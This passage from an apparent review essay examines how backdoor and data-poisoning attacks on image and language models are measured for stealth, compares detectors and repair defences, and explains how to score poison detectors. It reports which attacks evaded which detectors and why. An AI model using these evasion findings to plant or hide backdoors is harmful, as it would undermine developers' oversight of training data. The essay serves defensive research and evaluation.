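| Qi and colleagues (text) | Sentences remain grammatical | Sentence structure as the trigger | ONION missed it | Narrow |
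| Yan and colleagues (text) | No single word gives the attack away | Several trigger words in natural text | ONION and CUBE missed it, DeBITE worked | Broad |
| You and colleagues (text) | Sentences read naturally | Writing style as the trigger | ONION missed it, CUBE worked | Broad |

The entries for WaNet, IAD and Adap-patch follow the account by Xu and colleagues, and those for the last three text attacks follow Fendley and colleagues. The original papers may contain further tests. The nine attacks illustrate the range of evidence and are not a random sample, so the number of attacks in each grade does not show how common that grade is.

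The available counts don't settle that question either. Of the 65 papers that Fendley and colleagues reviewed, 39 deal with poison or models meant to look normal, and 35 deal with attacks that persist despite defences. But a paper can address stealth without running a detector, and "defences" here includes repair methods.

A "narrow" grade can be very weak evidence that an attack evades detection. In their review, Fendley and colleagues found that nearly all the attacks tested against ONION remained effective. Many of these attacks do not rely on a single odd word, so ONION had little to find. A more informative test would use a detector that has a chance of succeeding. For example, the review mentions an attack by Du and colleagues that left strongly clustered outputs. The reviewers think CUBE would probably work well against it, but note that this was "not directly tested".

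### Twelve attacks and seventeen defences

Xu and colleagues studied how attacks fare against defences that the attacks' designers did not plan for. They collected 17 defences and 12 existing attacks, including several whose inputs or features look normal. They focused particularly on defences that work on the model's weights, a type rarely tried in earlier attack papers.

They measured how strongly each neuron k reacts to the trigger:

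TAC(k) = average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(x with trigger)‖ over a few clean images x,

where f_k is the neuron's output. In a clean model no neuron reacted strongly. In the backdoored models, some of the 512 neurons in one layer reacted much more strongly than the rest. Removing the most sensitive ones disabled the backdoor in all ten of the attacks examined this way, with little loss of accuracy. A defender cannot compute this measure, because it requires the trigger. Practical methods have to guess which neurons matter from other signs, such as unusually large weights.

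One such method, FT-SAM, trains the model further in a way that shrinks unusually large weights. On CIFAR-10, all 12 attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time with no defence. After FT-SAM, no attack's success rate exceeded 24%, and ten had rates below 6%. The model's accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points. Making an attack harder to see did not help it survive such defences. Across four methods that remove suspicious neurons, the average success rate fell to 2.6% for WaNet, which warps images invisibly, and to 33.9% for BadNets, which adds a visible patch. Xu and colleagues suspect that an attack that barely changes the pixels needs a stronger response inside the model to work.

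The results depend on the defence and the data. Fine-Pruning, an older method, left six of the 12 attacks above 90%. On larger photographs from ImageNet, the researchers tried eight of the attacks against three repair methods, and one, AdvDoor, stayed above 60% against all three.

In this comparison, the researchers tested only nine of the 17 defences against all 12 attacks. Those nine are repair methods, so their results are weak evidence about detection. The other eight are detectors, but the researchers tested them only against their own attack and at most three others.

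Xu and colleagues were also promoting a rival attack, Grond. It goes beyond data poisoning because the attacker controls the training process and repeatedly weakens the neurons that stand out. When the researchers tried to get the same effect through the data alone, one pruning method cut the attack's success rate from 90.8% to 5.8%.

The researchers' evidence that Grond evades detection is mixed. The five detectors that examine finished models flagged at most five of 20 Grond models at any poisoning rate. But the comparison has no positive control, an attack known to be detectable that would show whether the detectors work in this setting. The researchers also don't report false-alarm rates for clean models, although they remark that one of the five detectors often flags them. Their test of two detectors that check inputs is stronger, because one flagged every BadNets input and none of Grond's,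 which shows that it worked in this setting but missed Grond.

CT, the detector that examines training data, found 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned images at a poisoning rate of 5%. At 2.5%, it found only 115 of 1,250 and flagged 7,220 clean images. The paper counts Grond as resistant to CT, but this is true only at the lower rates. A test at a single rate could have led readers to either conclusion, depending on the rate.

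### Why papers leave the test out

Researchers may omit a detection test for any of the five reasons below. Authors state two of them, and the other three are inferences from how papers are written and what experiments cost.

Fendley and colleagues state that poisoning research has few standard measures that work across tasks and types of data. This lack explains why stealth claims are hard to compare. It is a weaker excuse for leaving out a detection test, because authors can report a named detector's detection and false-alarm rates without an agreed standard.

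Fendley and colleagues also state that many detectors do not transfer between types of data. Neural Cleanse, for example, needs labels, which models that generate code usually lack. This is an obstacle for work on language models, where authors sometimes have to develop a new defence for their own attack. It cannot explain the lack of detection tests for image attacks on CIFAR-10, because researchers developed several of the standard detectors on that dataset. It also does not apply to methods that work directly on the text, such as counting words.

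Papers may also omit a detection test because retraining takes too much computing, though this is an inference. A thorough test filters the data and trains a new model to see whether the attack still succeeds, which requires a lot of computing if the model takes weeks to train. Sun and colleagues could have done this, since each of their roughly 550 fine-tuning runs took only about half an hour on one graphics processor. Their main analysis covers 72 combinations of task, planted content and design, each on 12 models. Retraining one model on filtered data for every combination would have added about 36 hours of processor time to the 275 they used. They could have run the filters alone without any training.

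Another plausible reason is that success rates attract more attention than detection rates. Fendley and colleagues report that a success rate above 90% is a common benchmark for calling an attack successful, but they mention no comparable threshold for detection. Authors with limited time and pages may run another experiment to raise the success rate rather than one that could weaken the paper's main result. Confirming this would take interviews or a study of peer reviews.

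The last inferred reason best fits the two papers that did not test detection. A paper's threat model describes what the attacker knows, can do and wants, and it often leaves out the defender. Sun and colleagues define a successful attack by a high success rate and low spillover, and also require normal quality on other tasks. He and colleagues specify what the attacker can access and how large the changes may be. Neither definition includes someone who runs a detector on the data, and each paper measures what its definition covers. Even the framework that Fendley and colleagues propose to standardize the field describes an attack through four sets of choices, all made by the attacker. It includes stealthiness as a measure but does not require authors to specify who is trying to detect the attack, with what access and at what false-alarm rate.

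### The case for publishing an untested attack

An attack can be worth publishing before anyone has tried to detect it, because defenders need to know that it is possible and a suitable detector for a new kind of attack may not exist yet. He et al. make this argument briefly when they write that a defence "naturally follows" from a new attack. They propose one in the same paper, a training method that counteracts the steep rise in loss. It made a model trained on poisoned data more robust than an ordinary clean model, but less accurate (71% compared with 81%).

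*PoisonForge* is useful in the same way. It shows that larger models are not reliably safer and that the training method matters. With LoRA, a popular technique that saves compute by training a small set of added weights, the attack succeeded in 43.1% of cases on average across three models. When the researchers updated all the models' weights instead, it succeeded in 4.7%. A developer can act on that result without knowing whether any filter would catch the poems. Sun and colleagues also released their code and configurations, so others can run the missing detection tests.

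None of these benefits depends on calling an attack "stealthy", and a developer who takes the word to mean that filters are useless may not run any.

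## Measuring the traces an attack leaves

Researchers who invent an attack have both the clean and the poisoned versions of their data and models. They can measure the difference between the two, which earlier sections called a footprint, without running a detector. Since the same measures apply to many attacks, researchers can also use them to compare attacks that nobody has tested against the same detectors.

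### Measures for inputs, features and weights

For images, the simplest measure is the distance between a picture x and the same picture with the trigger, T(x). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is

‖T(x) − x‖ₚ = (Σ |T(x)ᵢ − xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the Lp norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and with p = 2 it is the straight-line distance. As p grows, it approaches the largest change to any single value. The choice of p can decide which attack looks stealthier. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured a total change of 13.2 for BadNets, which adds a small patch, and 230 for Blend, which mixes a faint second picture into the whole image. But the largest single change was 0.81 for BadNets and only 0.19 for Blend.

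Pixel distances also don't always match how different two images look to people. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many values, but few viewers would notice. Two other measures approximate human vision. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two images, and gives identical images a score of 1. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a fixed network trained on other pictures and measures how far apart their features are.

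To measure a footprint in the features, researchers ask how far the poisoned examples lie from the clean ones inside the trained model. The silhouette score of one example is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the other examples in its own group and b is its average distance to the other group. A poisoned image that lies 2 units from other poisoned images and 8 from clean ones scores 0.75. If both distances are 8, it scores 0. The average over all examples is close to 1 when the groups are separate and close to 0 when they are mixed.

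The sliced-Wasserstein distance compares the groups by projecting all the examples onto a line, computing how far one group's points would have to move to match the other's, and averaging the result over several lines. Tajalli and colleagues used a version that concentrates on lines that help tell the groups apart.

The silhouette score can mislead because it treats all the poison as a single group. WaNet's poisoned images form several clumps, one for each class the pictures came from, and these can lower the score even if each clump overlaps with clean images. Tajalli and colleagues therefore added a measure that takes each clump separately, adds its spread to that of the clean images, and divides the sum by the distance between the two centres. A high value means the poison is well mixed with clean images.

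Measures for weights look at a network's channels, groups of neurons that each respond to one pattern anywhere in the picture. One of these measures is based on the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′ to the channel f. Researchers can calculate an upper bound on L from the weights alone. A channel with a high bound can react strongly to a small change, which a backdoor needs if a small patch is to override the rest of the picture. The other measure is the trigger-activated change that Xu and colleagues used to find neurons that react to a trigger.

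Either measure alone can identify the wrong channel. A sensitive channel may have nothing to do with the trigger, and a channel that reacts to the trigger may have little influence on the prediction. A large trigger will also change the channels of a clean model. Tajalli and colleagues correct for this by dividing the trigger-activated change in the backdoored model by the change in a clean model, then multiplying the result by the Lipschitz bound.

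### Ten attacks on four datasets

Tajalli and colleagues applied these and other measures to ten attacks. They used CIFAR-10, the similar but more varied CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, and Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes from ImageNet. They trained ResNet18 and VGG16, which are networks built from channels, and ViT-Small, which is a transformer, like most language models.

The main comparison covers only ResNet18. Nine attacks at two poisoning rates on four datasets make 72 configurations. The tenth attack, DFBA, edits a finished model and has no poisoning rate, so it adds four, for a total of 76. The table gives each attack's average position among the configurations on the same dataset, from 0 for the smallest footprint to 1 for the largest.

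| Attack | Trigger | What the attacker controls | Inputs | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | Some training data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Faint second image | Some training data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Patch | Several patches | Some training data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Faint second image | Some training data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Optimized pattern | Some training data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
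| WaNet | Slight warp | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Fewer colour shades | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Grond | Optimized pattern | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Style filter | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Patch | Finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack left the smallest traces in inputs, Adap-Patch in features and Grond in weights. Grond performed most evenly across all three, but it scored only 0.42 in inputs, where it did worst.

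BppAttack and Grond both need control of the training process. Among the five attacks that only poison data, BadNets did best in inputs, Adap-Patch in features and Narcissus in weights. All five had values of at least 0.38 in weights, twice Grond's 0.19.

Tajalli and colleagues then tested whether the measures rank attacks similarly by the size of their footprints. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 if two measures put the configurations in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Each number in the table is an average over pairs of measures.

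| Measures compared | Within each dataset | All datasets together | 95% interval for all datasets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Feature with feature | +0.61 | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Weight with weight | +0.50 | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Input with feature | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input with weight | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Feature with weight | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

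A trigger's visibility is therefore almost unrelated to how well the poison mixes with clean examples inside the model. The correlation of −0.28 between inputs and weights suggests that attacks with less visible triggers leave larger traces in the weights, as Xu and colleagues had suspected, but its interval includes zero. Tajalli and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling whole attacks, because configurations of the same attack are not independent and there are only ten attacks. Some individual pairs of measures do show a clear trade-off. For example, the interval for total pixel change and the combined weight measure is −0.80 to −0.47.

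The evidence is better that the measures cannot replace each other. Measures taken in the same place agreed more than measures taken in different places, by 0.50 (interval 0.28 to 0.62). Some of that difference comes from near-duplicates, because several measures are calculated from others. Removing three of these reduced the difference to 0.35 (interval 0.09 to 0.52).

Some individual measurements are also unstable. When the researchers retrained four of the attacks with different random seeds, the Lipschitz bound and the trigger-activated change typically varied by about 17%, while the feature measures and the combined weight measure varied by 1% to 7%. The attacks' ranking by Lipschitz bound changed from one seed to the next, with an average rank correlation of −0.07. If a paper trains only one model and reports a slightly lower bound than a rival attack's, that is very weak evidence of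 a difference between the attacks.

The ranking of attacks by feature footprint also depends on the type of network. It was similar on ResNet18 and VGG16 (rank correlation 0.73) but less so on ResNet18 and the transformer, ViT-Small (0.35). The study has no weight results for ViT-Small because both weight measures are defined for channels, which transformers lack. Similar weight measurements on language models would first need new definitions.

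### Small footprints from failed attacks

An attack that fails may leave almost no trace, because the model has not learned the backdoor. For example, BppAttack on Imagenette succeeded in only 1% of cases at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Its trigger-activated change was 0.39 and its sliced-Wasserstein distance was 0.04, both among the smallest in the study. At a rate of 5%, it succeeded in 74% of cases, and these measures rose to 59.2 and 1.34.

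To see whether such failures explained their results, Tajalli and colleagues repeated the analysis without the weaker attacks. Requiring a success rate of at least 60% removed 15 of the 76 configurations, and requiring 80% removed 25. BppAttack still had the smallest footprint in inputs, Adap-Patch in features and Grond in weights. With the 60% requirement, the correlation between features and weights fell from +0.35 to +0.29, so part of it probably came from failed attacks leaving small footprints in both. The negative correlation between inputs and weights strengthened from −0.24 to −0.32.

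The 80% requirement left only one configuration each for Adap-Patch and Grond, so the researchers retrained both 14 more times on CIFAR-10 and compared them with 28 models backdoored by four other attacks. In every run, Adap-Patch had a smaller feature footprint than all 28 models on two of the three feature measures, and Grond had a smaller weight footprint than all 28 on two of the three weight measures. Adap-Patch's values on the third feature measure and Grond's on the third weight measure overlapped with those of the other models.

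There is still a trade-off between success and stealth in features and weights, but almost none in inputs. Adap-Patch on TinyImageNet, the configuration with the smallest feature footprint, succeeded in only 41.6% of cases, while attacks with success rates near 100% left larger traces. Tajalli and colleagues recommend that papers report footprints and success rates together.

The success rate can be misleading, particularly for text. Attacks that use writing style or sentence structure as a trigger have to rewrite the whole sentence, and even an unpoisoned model may misclassify the result. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, found that the trigger was not the main reason for the high success rates of such attacks. They propose subtracting the success rate on a clean model from the rate on the poisoned one. If rewritten reviews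 get the attacker's label from a poisoned model 90% of the time and from a clean one 40% of the time, the backdoor accounts for only 50 percentage points. Without this subtraction, a paper could report high success and few traces for a backdoor that has little effect.

### Different triggers in training and in use

Some attacks use a weak trigger in the training data and a stronger one later to activate the backdoor. Narcissus is the clearest case among the ten. On CIFAR-10, it changed each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255 brightness levels in the training images, but by up to 48 in the activating images. Structural similarity to the original picture fell from 0.82 to 0.53. For Adap-Patch, the straight-line distance from the original rose from 2.1 to 6.8.

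A developer who checks the training data sees only the weak trigger, whereas a filter on incoming requests has to detect the strong one. Measurements of the training images alone therefore don't show how well that filter would work, and an average over both kinds of image wouldn't accurately describe either. Tajalli and colleagues measured the two kinds separately for Narcissus and the two Adap attacks. They also advise authors to state the image size, because a patch of fixed size covers a smaller share of a larger image.

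### The objection that defenders cannot measure footprints

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't compare images with and without it. Only the Lipschitz bound, among the study's measures, can be computed from the model's weights alone. The rest need clean data and either the trigger or a list of which training examples are poisoned, and the combined weight measure also needs a clean model trained on the same data. Someone who had all this wouldn't need a detector, so a large footprint may not help defenders find the attack.

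The Lipschitz bound is not much help on its own either. On CIFAR-10 it was 6.1 for the clean model and 17.8 for DFBA, a difference a defender could notice, but the two Blend models fell on either side of the clean one, at 5.8 and 6.5. Grond's values were 3.6 and 3.2, which Tajalli and colleagues count as a small footprint because their ideal value is zero. A defender who knew the usual values for clean models might find such low ones suspicious, although on TinyImageNet Grond's bound was close to the clean model's.

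Tajalli and colleagues agree that their measures are not detection methods. They intend the measures for comparing attacks and for auditors with full access. They don't rely on detectors instead because the available ones are incomplete and keep changing, whereas a measured footprint shows where a future detector could check for an attack.

The researchers also tested whether the traces an attack leaves are related to how well defences perform against it. They ran ten defences, including Neural Cleanse, SPECTRE and STRIP, on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and adjusted the results for the dataset and for how well each attack worked before the defence was applied. Feature measures were most closely related to the results of detectors that examine features, and weight measures to the results of methods that repair weights. No single measure predicted the results of all ten defences.

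This is a good reason to measure footprints in addition to running detectors, not as a replacement. A large footprint shows that a difference exists, but only a test can show whether a defender without the trigger would find it. A footprint may also look small only because of the measures chosen, and Tajalli and colleagues concede that attackers could design attacks to score well on any fixed set of measures.

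### Grading attacks by the statistics they preserve

The measures so far compare individual examples or models. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, instead examine which statistics of the whole dataset an attack changes. Their attack on image-generating models changes how often two features occur together, but not how often either occurs.

Suppose a dataset has 100 portraits, of which 50 show a smile and 50 show a hat. At first 25 show both, 25 show neither, and 25 show each feature alone. After poisoning, 45 show both, 45 show neither and 5 show each alone. There are still 50 smiles and 50 hats. The correlation between the two features (the Matthews correlation coefficient) has risen from 0 to

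(45 × 45 − 5 × 5) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.8,

and a generator trained on the portraits would tend to put hats on smiling people. Mohus and colleagues grade attacks on a scale that starts with three levels:

- **Level 0** attacks change the number of examples. A defender who knows the size of the clean dataset can notice.
- **Level 1** attacks change how often a single feature occurs. The defender needs to know the correct frequency of every feature.
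- **Level 2** attacks keep those frequencies but change how often two features occur together. The defender needs the correct frequency of every pair.

On this scale, the ten Guatemala poems are at Level 0 because they make the dataset ten examples longer. If they had replaced ten ordinary examples, they would be at Level 1, because mentions of Guatemala would still be too frequent.

The levels describe a hypothetical detector that knows the statistics of the clean dataset, and Mohus and colleagues did not build or run one. Checking for Level 2 attacks seems feasible for labelled features, although they argue that there are too many combinations of features to check in practice. A dataset with 40 labelled features has 780 pairs, which a computer can count very quickly, and their own proposed defence begins by measuring the association in every labelled pair. Their better argument is that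 the attacker can choose features nobody has labelled. Strong associations also occur naturally, as with the tennis balls that Khaddaj and colleagues found in ImageNet's cat pictures, so the defender would still have to decide which ones are suspicious.

Mohus and colleagues tested the attack by training ten image generators on clean data and ten on poisoned data in each setting. With the D-GAN generator and a set of celebrity photographs, the correlation between high cheekbones and being male rose from −0.14 to +0.44, while the frequency of each feature did not change significantly. In the worked example for these two features, the attacker replaces 58% of the training images. In a separate test with another pair of features, the effect was significant once the attacker controlled more than about 10% of the data.

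Mohus and colleagues' evidence on image quality is weaker than they suggest. They set out to show that poisoning does not significantly change the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of generated images with those of training images, and they describe the results as nearly identical. But in their own statistical tests, the differences were significant for both pairs of facial features with D-GAN (p < 0.001 and p = 0.038), though not with a second generator. They argue that a real victim would have no clean generator to compare with. Tajalli and colleagues would still count such a difference as a footprint, even if the victim could not measure it.

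### Fluency and accidental triggering in text

Researchers who work on text have mostly measured how natural the poisoned examples look. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) proposed one such measure, the detection success rate, which assesses how well a trigger blends into its text. They also proposed the false triggered rate, which measures how often ordinary text sets off the backdoor. A trigger can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a complete sentence about having watched a film last weekend looks natural in a review, but people often write parts of that sentence, and those parts may be enough to activate the backdoor. Users could then notice strange results without a detector.

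Much of the later work relies on perplexity and on the number of grammar errors, which a program counts. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* introduced a different measure in the same year as Yang and colleagues. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) calculates the share of the text that the trigger takes up:

S = E × (length of the trigger) / (length of the text),

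where E is the smallest number of insertions that changes the model's prediction. Lower values count as stealthier. A meaningless four-letter string inserted three times into a text of 240 characters has a value of 0.05. A natural sentence of 60 characters has a value of 0.25 even if it appears once, although a reader would be more likely to notice the string.

Perplexity, like any naturalness score, should be compared with its value for clean text. In *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), clean examples averaged 52 in a dataset of news articles, 296 in one of film reviews and 660 in HSOL, a dataset for detecting offensive language. Poisoned text with a perplexity of 50 would look ordinary among the news articles but unusually fluent in HSOL. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023) reports an average of 41.7 for its rewritten examples, more than 100 lower than the averages for two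 older rewriting attacks. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) uses a better measure, the increase in perplexity and grammar errors compared with the original text.

Poisoned text may be detectable even if it has no higher perplexity and no more grammar errors than the original text. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) reports that most of the poisoned text rewritten by a language model had lower perplexity and fewer grammar errors than the original examples, and interprets this as a sign that the text is more natural. A filter that flags only high perplexity would miss such text, but one that also flags unusually low perplexity might catch it.

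Different measures can also favour different attacks. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* found that attacks that insert a word or character stay closer to the original text than attacks that rewrite it, but the rewritten text was more fluent. In *Punctuation Matters! Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Language Models* (2023), inserting rare words did best on perplexity, grammar and similarity to the original, probably because it changes so little of the text. However, ONION is designed to detect this kind of trigger. In *Large Language Models are Good Attackers*, by contrast, two insertion attacks had higher perplexity and more grammar errors than clean text. Despite these conflicts, *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) lists perplexity and grammar errors as indicators of stealth.

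### What human readers were asked to do

Researchers often use automatic scores in place of human judgement. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* and *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* both use perplexity and grammar errors to assess whether people would notice a trigger. Mohus and colleagues base their claim that their poisoned images are indistinguishable from clean ones on sample pictures rather than a study with viewers.

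*Kallima* (2022) had human participants label poisoned texts and calculated how often their labels matched those in the dataset. They matched much more often for clean-label attacks than for attacks that change labels, for which the study used a random sample of 20 texts. The method is close to the labelling test that Fendley and colleagues proposed three years later. But participants choosing between "positive" and "negative" are not looking for tampering, and may pass over an odd phrase that they would have reported if asked.

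A direct test would mix poisoned and clean examples and ask people which ones look suspicious. It would need more than 20 poisoned examples, because even if readers missed all 20, the true detection rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, someone who read all 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted would notice about 35 of them.

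## How to score a detector on poisoned data

Researchers test whether a detector catches an attack by running the detector on a dataset in which they know which examples are poisoned, and counting its mistakes. The detection rate is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags. It is only meaningful alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of clean examples flagged, because a detector that flags every example has a detection rate of 100%.

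Some published results come close to this extreme. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared several filters in *TraceGuard* on 19 poisoning attacks against models that learn from pictures paired with text. One filter, VDC, looks for pictures that do not match their text. On an attack called Text-Guided Backdoor, it flagged 74.7% of the poisoned examples but also 65.5% of the clean ones. Deleting the same number of examples at random would have removed about two thirds of the poison.

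A detector's false-alarm rate must be measured on clean data that resembles the data it will be used on. Li and colleagues also ran their detector, TraceGuard, on datasets that contained no poison. It removed 5% of CC3M, a collection of captioned pictures. When they mixed CC3M in equal parts with three other sources, TraceGuard removed 41.4% of the CC3M examples and only 5.7% of the examples from one of the other sources. The rate measured on CC3M alone would have been too low by a factor of about eight for the CC3M examples in the mixture.

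### Rare poison and many false alarms

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms if nearly all the data is clean. Suppose 250 of a developer's 1,000,000 documents are poisoned. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 225 poisoned documents and about 10,000 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 225 | 25 | 250 |
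| Clean | 9,998 | 989,752 | 999,750 |
| Total | 10,223 | 989,777 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, here 225 / 10,223, or 2.2%. Whether that is good enough depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Deleting them all would remove about 1% of the dataset, which many developers could accept. Checking them by hand would mean reading about 45 documents for every poisoned one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.02% for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

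Precision also depends on the poisoning rate. If 25,000 of the million documents were poisoned, the same detector would have a precision of 70%. A paper that tests a detector on heavily poisoned data can therefore report a much higher precision than a developer with little poison would get. Detection and false-alarm rates don't depend on the poisoning rate, so readers can use them to calculate the precision for any poisoning rate.

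### What AUROC leaves out

When a detector scores examples, the user must choose a threshold above which to flag them. Lowering the threshold finds more poison but causes more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, called AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every poisoned example scores higher than every clean one.

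Papers often report AUROC because it summarizes a detector in one number without a choice of threshold. But it averages over all thresholds, including those with too many false alarms to be usable. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about a related task, predicting whether a given example was in a model's training data. The paper examines a simple method that predicts "yes" when the model's error on the example is low. This method was right 60% of the time on an equal mix of training examples and others, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it found none of the training examples.

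Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the detection rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate and plotting the ROC curve on a logarithmic scale, which makes the low rates visible. Later work on the same task supports this. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two methods that both had an AUROC of about 0.81 but differed widely at very low false-alarm rates. *LeakBoost* (2026) adds a partial AUROC, which covers only the part of the curve with few false alarms.

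Poison detectors have the same problem. Suppose the scores of clean and poisoned examples follow bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2) and detection rate = Φ(d − t),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and t is the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the clean average. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to d = 2.33. To keep false alarms at 1%, t must also be 2.33, which puts the threshold exactly at the centre of the poisoned scores, so the detector finds half of the poison. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, t rises to 3.09, and the detection rate falls to Φ(−0.76), or 22%.

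| AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Detection rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.95, which many readers would consider excellent, would miss 125 of the 250 poisoned documents in the example at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 194 at 0.1%. Real scores often don't follow bell curves, so the detection rate may be higher or lower than in the table. Researchers already have the scores and can report the detection rate directly.

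### Setting the threshold

A researcher can set the threshold by running the detector on examples known to be clean and choosing the score that only 1% of them exceed. The researcher should then measure the false-alarm rate on other clean examples, because the threshold is fitted to the first set. Lower false-alarm rates require more clean examples, since with only 1,000, a threshold for a 0.1% rate would depend on a single extreme score.

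Many tests, including the comparison of SPECTRE with two older detectors, use the true poisoning rate. A defender doesn't know that rate, or even whether there is any poison.

Li and colleagues make this a design requirement: TraceGuard has to decide how much to remove without knowing the poisoning rate. It works in four steps:

1. Compute six features of every example with publicly available models. Some features compare neighbours, for example by checking whether similar pictures also have similar texts. Others measure how often a phrase recurs in the dataset, or whether deleting a phrase makes a text fit its picture's neighbours better.
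2. Combine the features into five rankings and count, for each example, how many rankings place it in their top 10%.
3. Choose one ranking and try cutting it off at several fixed shares p of the dataset. For each cut, let c be the average count above it minus the average count below it. Select the share with the largest p(c − 2), as long as c is at least 1.
4. Adjust the selection by looking for uncommon phrases that its members share, or for a sharp drop in the feature values.

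The average count over the whole dataset is 0.5, because each of the five rankings has 10% of the examples in its top 10%. Suppose the top 5% of the chosen ranking have an average count of 4. The rest average 0.32, so c is 3.68 and the value to maximize is 0.05 × 1.68 = 0.084. If extending the cut to 10% lowers the average above it to 2.5, c falls to 2.22 and the value to 0.022, so TraceGuard would select the top 5%.

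Across the 19 attacks, TraceGuard found 98.4% of the poison on average, with a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. In a separate test, Li and colleagues poisoned 20% of a dataset with an attack called BadCLIP++. TraceGuard removed 20.07% of the data, including all the poison, and the attack success rate dropped from 99.2% to 4.0%. A fixed rule that removed the top 5% left the success rate at 97.6%.

The method can also set a poor threshold. With another attack at a poisoning rate of 20%, TraceGuard found only 3.4% of the poison, and the attack still succeeded in 90.4% of cases. When the researchers used their knowledge of the true rate to remove the highest-ranked 20%, the attack succeeded in 0.01% of cases. A paper that set its threshold this way would have reported a nearly perfect defence, but a real defender couldn't do the same without knowing the poisoning rate.

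TraceGuard doesn't use clean data for calibration either, which probably contributes to its false alarms. If no cut separates the examples well enough, it starts from the smallest share of examples on its list instead of from none. On datasets without poison, it removed between 5% and 20% of the examples. With comparable clean data, a developer could choose the false-alarm rate in advance.

### How much a missed attack proves

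A detector that flags none of the poisoned examples in a test may still be able to find some. If it misses all n examples, the highest detection rate r that fits this result at 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 10 examples, r is 26%, and for 300 it is about 1%. When the number of examples is large, r is approximately 3 divided by that number.

A filter that flagged none of ten poisoned poems like those of Sun and colleagues might still catch a quarter of such poems in the long run. By the same formula, a filter that flagged none of the 1,000 ordinary examples could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms in a million documents.

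The formula treats the examples as independent. Poisoned examples from one attack usually aren't, because they share a trigger or a planted word and often come from the same program. A detector that misses one is likely to miss the others for the same reason.

Li and colleagues put 600 poisoned examples into a dataset of 100,000, divided equally between BadCLIP++ and Patch Backdoor, an attack that marks pictures with a small patch. TraceGuard found all 300 BadCLIP++ examples but only 14 of the 300 with a patch. When they divided the 600 equally among four attacks, including these two, TraceGuard found at least 90% of the patch examples but only one of the 150 from BadCLIP++. Someone who saw only the four-attack test and treated the 150 examples as independent would conclude that the detection rate for BadCLIP++ was at most about 3%, even though it was 100% in the two-attack test.

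A standard correction for grouped samples gives an idea of how much information is lost. If the results for any two examples have a correlation of ρ, then n examples are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 300 poisoned examples count for about 10, and the upper limit on the detection rate is back near 26%.

It is therefore better to build many poison sets, each with a new trigger or planted phrase, and to count each set as one trial. If the detector gives one verdict on a whole dataset or model, that is the only way to count. If a filter missed the poison in all 72 combinations from Sun and colleagues' main analysis, the upper limit on its detection rate for such sets would be about 4%. That limit is somewhat optimistic, because the same language model wrote the poisoned responses in every set.

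Researchers who test several attacks should also report the results for each one separately. When Li and colleagues included fewer BadCLIP++ examples in a second mixture of the same four attacks, TraceGuard's overall detection rate rose from 70.2% to 85.5%, although it found none of the BadCLIP++ examples.

### Positive and random-removal controls

When a detector misses an attack, a positive control shows whether the detector works in that setting at all. The control attack should be easy to detect and should use the same kind of data, the same settings and a similar number of poisoned examples as the missed attack.

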